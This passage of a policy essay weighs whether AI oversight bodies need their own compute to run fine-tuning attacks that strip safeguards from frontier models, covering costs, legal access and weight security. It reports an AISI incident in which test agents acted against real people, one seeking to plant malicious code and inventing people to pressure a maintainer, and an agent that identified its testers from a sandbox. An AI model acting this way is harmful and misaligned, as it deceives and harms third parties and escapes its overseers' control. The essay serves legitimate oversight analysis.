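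Some of these ratings seem too harsh for a properly isolated test. The concern about manipulation is that someone will plant a hidden fault that affects everyone who later uses the model. But an overseer would attack a separate copy that no customer uses, so the fault would not reach customers. Theft is rated only "medium" for write access, compared with "high" for read access to the model's internals. A service that trains the model on request without revealing its weights would therefore avoid one of the most serious risks. A trillion-parameter model fills about 2 terabytes, so limiting the service's outgoing data would make copying the model slow and easy to notice.

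The danger of misuse is harder to dismiss, because a successful attack leaves a capable model without refusals on the developer's servers. But a helpful-only model poses the same danger, and Charnock and colleagues include access to one in their lowest access level. An attack that only removes refusals therefore adds little risk. Using reinforcement learning to make the model better at biology or hacking adds more, and requires tighter control over who can query the resulting model.

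Hurel and colleagues recommend sandboxed fine-tuning, which keeps the altered model in an isolated environment. They also recommend systems that prevent data export, security screening for staff, session logs and passwords that expire automatically. Most of these measures are routine in other industries that let auditors see confidential information. Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2, including unscreened fine-tuning, is feasible for frontier companies today. Developers may not be fully reassured by this conclusion, because two of Charnock's coauthors, O'Brien and Casper, run tampering experiments themselves and would benefit from more access.

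But the RUSI project had Google's support, and its conclusion also favours testing. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's first recommendation is that security concerns shouldn't hinder evaluations that are critical for safety. Their report covers independent evaluators but not government regulators, some of which already have secure buildings and security-cleared staff. The objection that outsiders can't keep a secret is probably weaker for those regulators.

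## Whether overseers need training infrastructure of their own

An overseer with cleared staff and a secure building still needs enough linked chips and a model to train on them before it can run a tampering test by itself. It can buy the chips and download open-weight models for free, but a closed model's weights stay with the developer unless a law or an agreement gives the overseer access. Public overseers differ a lot in which of these resources they have.

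### What governments have and what they can demand

Britain has plenty of chips for this testing. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guarantees AISI a dedicated share of the AI Research Resource, the country's pool of public AI computers, to use as it chooses. The roadmap does not specify how many chips that share includes, but the pool's main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,444 H100s, according to a UK government call for researchers (2025). The sweep of 360 attacks on the hypothetical large model takes about 60,000 chip-hours, so it would occupy all of Isambard-AI for 11 hours, or a twentieth of it for nine days.

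AISI's access to closed models is much less secure because it depends on collaborations that AISI calls voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Anthropic and OpenAI then launched more models on 22 September. The White House had asked both firms not to share these with AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

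The White House dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as "very confident" that the UK could test the latest models. Narayan added that anyone relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

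A bigger British cluster would have made no difference that month. AISI had no legal right to access unreleased models, so it would have had none to run on the extra chips.

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) instead describes AISI helping industry work out good practice that might later inform formal standards, without seeking to mandate requirements. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) also favours regulating AI according to how people use it, which spreads the job across existing regulators. A medicines regulator might well check software that reads scans, but it's unlikely to fine-tune a frontier model to test whether the model will help with a pathogen.

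CAISI, the American counterpart, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Stan reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to US reviews before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the White House's framework for testing models' hacking ability as also voluntary, though after September a developer might doubt that a White House request is truly voluntary. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISSI officials will move to the White House. The move may solve some coordination problems, but it puts the testers very close to the politicians.

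The European Commission has the strongest powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when the documents it has requested don't show whether the developer is complying, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. It may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

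That wording doesn't mention weights or fine-tuning. A fine-tuning API is still an API, so the Commission could probably demand an unscreened one. Custom training on the developer's servers seems to count as a "further appropriate technical means". It's less clear that the Commission could demand a copy of the weights. It could argue that it needs the weights to test whether a safeguard would hold up against someone who stole them, and the developer could reply that hosted training would give the same answer with less risk. A court may have to decide. The Act also doesn't provide any computers, so the Commission would have to buy, borrow or hire them.

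### Four places to run the test

An overseer can build a cluster, rent one from a cloud company, apply for time on a public research computer, or work on the developer's servers. The table compares these four options for a test of a very large model.

| | Own cluster | Rented cloud | Shared public computer | Developer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | High | High, unless the cloud company has a stake in the model | High | Low |
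| Secrecy of test methods | Best | Good, with the right contract | Fair, since an outside operator runs the machine | Poor |
| Speed | Immediate once built | Depends on finding enough linked chips | Depends on allocations and queues | Depends on the developer |
| Cost | About $6.6 million a year for 256 chips | About $177,000 per sweep | Usually free to the user | Negotiable |
| Security of closed weights | As good as the overseer can make it | Adds a third party | Weak, with many outside users | Best, since the weights don't move |
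| Very large models | Up to the size it was built for | Yes | Yes | Yes, with training code that already works |

The cost estimate for owning a cluster assumes that 256 H100s cost as much to own for a year as to rent at $2.95 per chip-hour. Running them all year provides 2.24 million chip-hours, enough for 37 of the large sweeps. An overseer that tested ten large models a year would use about a quarter of this and could rent the same hours for $1.8 million, so owning looks wasteful until the tests become more thorough. With five random seeds for every attack, ten sweeps would need 3 million chip-hours, more than 256 chips could provide in a year.

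Running the attacked models also takes chips. AISI found that raising an AI agent's compute limit changes its measured ability. An overseer that scores a tampered model on long hacking tasks, not just multiple-choice questions, may therefore need much more compute than training alone requires.

Renting compute can create a conflict of interest because the big cloud providers have commercial interests in AI models. Google builds Gemini, Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic. An institute would rather not attack a model on its developer's cloud, where the parent company could in principle observe the tests. It can rent from another provider, but fewer providers offer larger clusters.

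The British roadmap includes plans to combine dedicated supercomputers, which have the fast links that training needs, with cloud computing for bursts of demand and for running finished models. This would suit tampering tests, because an overseer could do full fine-tuning on the dedicated machine and rent extra chips to generate thousands of answers.

Shared computers can provide large amounts of compute. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, a call from the UK's research funding agency, offers each project between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard over six or twelve months. One large sweep would be among the smallest projects it accepts. Start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI Unit can get up to a million GPU-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

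Getting the hours at the right time is harder. AISI has its own track, but an independent auditor would have to apply with everyone else, and the UKRI call gives priority to fields such as nuclear fusion, materials and medical research. According to the roadmap, Britain's public research computers are routinely oversubscribed. An auditor could easily still be waiting for an allocation while people download the model it wants to test. Hossain and colleagues avoided this problem because a nonprofit lent them the cluster on which they ran TamperBench, but a system of oversight can't depend on voluntary help.

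A shared computer is fine for testing an open-weight model, because the weights are already public. Few developers would agree to put a closed model on a computer that universities and start-ups also use, however well its operators separate the users.

### What an overseer gains from its own chips

If an overseer runs fine-tuning tests on its own infrastructure, the developer can't see the questions and attacks it uses, and so can't prepare its next model for them. The overseer can then reuse the same methods on next year's model and learn whether the safeguards have really improved. Keeping the methods private matters even more when the questions are sensitive. When it set up the institute, the UK government listed secure methods of fine-tuning among the tools it might develop.

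An overseer with chips can also test open-weight models without asking anyone for permission. These models are getting close to the best closed models. In July 2026, AISI reported that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. If a closed model worries an overseer, an open-weight model of similar ability may well be available within about six months.

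Testing a model after its release is too late to stop the release, but the result can still help a government judge how urgently to prepare and whether to believe the developer's claims about its next model. The overseer would learn more from testing before release, which for most open-weight models means persuading the developer to hand over the weights early. This is an easier request to make of an open-weight developer than of a closed one, because the open-weight developer is about to publish the weights anyway.

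Running fine-tuning attacks also teaches people how to judge them. Someone who has spent months getting these attacks to work will notice when a developer's report describes a bad learning rate or an attack that stopped too soon. That judgement is hard to get from reading papers. An institute that only reviews other people's tests will probably also struggle to hire people who are good at running them.

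These are good arguments for controlling the training, but most of them don't require owning the hardware. A rented cluster also lets the overseer choose its attacks, test open-weight models without permission, and keep its staff in practice. Owning the cluster adds more secrecy, freedom from a provider's terms, and chips that are available the day a model appears. Those advantages might justify a modest permanent cluster, but not one large enough for the worst case, since the overseer could rent the rest.

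Hardware also ages quickly. According to the roadmap, most of Britain's public research computers were due to reach the end of their service lives within 18 months of July 2025. An overseer that bought 200 H100s to hold a trillion-parameter model during full fine-tuning would now need only 89 B200s for the same task, and models will keep growing.

A second complaint is that each country may not need its own cluster, since AISI has tested models jointly with CAISSI and has agreements with Germany and Australia. Sharing software, questions and good training settings would save a lot of work. But some duplication is useful, because a safeguard's reputation should depend on several teams having tried to break it. TAR looked much worse after Qi and colleagues repeated its tests. The events of September 2026 are also a warning against relying entirely on an ally, even a close one.

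### When the test itself is dangerous

Each new cluster is another place from which weights or a tampered model could leak. The best evidence on how a capable overseer handles dangerous tests comes from an incident at AISI.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see the models' full ability. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

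On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The team noticed it through general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the tests as they ran.

The incident didn't involve fine-tuning or stolen weights, so it provides little direct evidence of how safely AISI could hold a closed model. But the delay matters because someone with three days could copy all 2 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model at 8 megabytes per second, a speed an ordinary office connection can reach. A transfer that large might set off an alarm sooner than the agents did, but an overseer shouldn't count on it. If the cluster can send out only one megabit per second in total, the same copy takes about six months.

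AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and made three changes with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests in real time, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. It could then resume most of its testing, about nine weeks after the incident. The response was decent and unusually open, but the episode also shows that one bad configuration can halt an institute's most important tests for two months.

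Tampering tests are easier to contain in one way, because neither the training nor a multiple-choice virology exam needs an internet connection. An overseer can run the whole sweep on machines with no outside connection and export only the scores. The danger comes when it tests what the attacked model can do with a browser or a terminal, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The overseer then has a reason to connect other systems to an agent that no longer refuses requests and may have had extra training in hacking.

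Containment at that stage can't depend on the model behaving well. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance on the Australian government's cyber security site, covers tests in which safeguards are reduced or disabled. It warns against relying on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards, and recommends credentials that expire quickly and emergency shutdowns that staff have rehearsed. AISI (2026) also concluded, in a later analysis of its incident, that the environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. Even a sealed environment can reveal more than its builders expect. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, despite countermeasures.

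All this favours a few well-run sites over many small ones. A five-person auditing firm can't call on its country's security agencies for help the way a government institute can, and it would be an easy target for anyone who wanted a frontier model without its refusals.

### Could the tester build a frontier model?

A state overseer given powerful computers and dangerous models might become a developer itself, or a government might use it as one, leaving nobody to check the result.

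The worry comes from confusing two very different sizes of computer. The table shows how long each of several machines would take to complete the 360-attack sweep and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less compute than that. The times assume that each chip performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and that the work divides perfectly between chips, which makes the larger machines look faster than they would be.

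| Machine | H100s | Sweep of 360 attacks | Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for LoRA on a trillion parameters | 32 | 78 days | 330 years |
| Enough for full fine-tuning | 256 | 10 days | 41 years |
| Isambard-AI | 5,444 | 11 hours | 1.9 years |
| Twenty Isambards | 108,880 | Under an hour | 35 days |

A 256-chip cluster built for tampering tests is too small to pretrain a frontier model. Renting enough chips for the training run would cost about $270 million, which an institute would struggle to hide in its accounts. The institute would also need trillions of tokens of good text and staff who know how to train such a model.

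The last row is less reassuring, because a government that controlled the whole AI Research Resource after its planned expansion could train a model of 2026's size in weeks. Under the roadmap, the resource would grow twentyfold, from 21 exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030 (an exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second). At the 2025 figure, the existing machines could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 55 days, but that figure seems to be the chips' theoretical peak in low-precision arithmetic, about thirteen times what they would sustain in training.

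Frontier models will presumably have advanced by then. In any case, Britain would have that ability because of its national research policy, whether or not AISI tested any safeguards. The sensible precaution is to keep the overseer's share small and separate, so that a tester can't use the rest of the pool without anyone noticing.

### What a copy of the weights would give

The worry is stronger when someone already has a model's weights, because they can skip pretraining, the step that takes the most compute. The cluster that would take 41 years to train a frontier model can remove a finished model's refusals in a few hours and then run it.

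The cluster could run enough AI agents at once to be of considerable use to a government for hacking. The hypothetical large model needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to generate one token. If each of the 256 chips performs 10¹⁴ operations a second when generating text, which is slower than in training, the cluster produces about 128,000 tokens a second. That is enough for around 2,500 agents at 50 tokens a second each, though long tasks would use more memory and lower the number.

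Governments can already get much of this by other means. They can buy access to the same models, and AISI tests some of them with the filters off. But a developer can see roughly what happens on its own servers and can cut off any customer, including a government. It could not cut off an overseer that had its own copy of the weights. However, an overseer that tested every leading developer's models on its own machines would be the only organisation holding all of them. Spies would want to steal the models, and the overseer's own ministers might want to use them.

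Which limits would help depends on which of these dangers they address.

A legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per project would prevent overseers from pretraining a frontier model, because it is a hundredth of the computing power needed for the frontier run. It would still allow a single attack on the large model, which takes about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and even a million-dollar reinforcement-learning test, which takes less than 4 × 10²³. The limit would rule out pretraining an unfiltered twin of a frontier model, but no overseer could afford to do that anyway. It would not address the 2,500 agents, because a model that already exists can do damage with far less computing power.

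Deletion limits how long the danger lasts. The overseer would receive the weights, run the test, and then destroy the weights and every altered copy. But nobody can prove they have kept no copy, and a sweep with full fine-tuning can leave dozens of 2-terabyte checkpoints to delete. Keeping everything encrypted and then destroying the key is simpler than finding every file, but it works only if nobody copied the weights while they were decrypted. Deletion also prevents the overseer from testing the model against attacks discovered later. To allow those tests, the developer could keep the original weights and agree to supply them again, with a digital fingerprint to show that they haven't changed.

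Hosting by a separate body makes secret misuse harder. The host would own the machines and guard the weights, but couldn't design tests. The overseer would send it attacks and receive scores, and couldn't run the model for any other purpose without the host noticing. Isambard already works a little like this, since a university hosts it and AISI is only one of its users, but a host for closed weights would need far stricter security. The arrangement protects well against a rogue employee or an overambitious director, but much less against a government that can give orders to both bodies, unless the law also makes the host answer to a court or a parliament.

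A developer could reasonably object to handing over its weights when its own servers can do the training, so an overseer should first demand hosted training with its own code, its own data and access to all the checkpoints. It should ask for a copy of the weights only if the developer refuses to give it this control or if the results don't make sense. The prospect of handing over a copy would give developers a good reason to make hosted training work, but the threat is credible only if the overseer has a secure cluster ready to receive the weights and staff who have practised on open-weight models.
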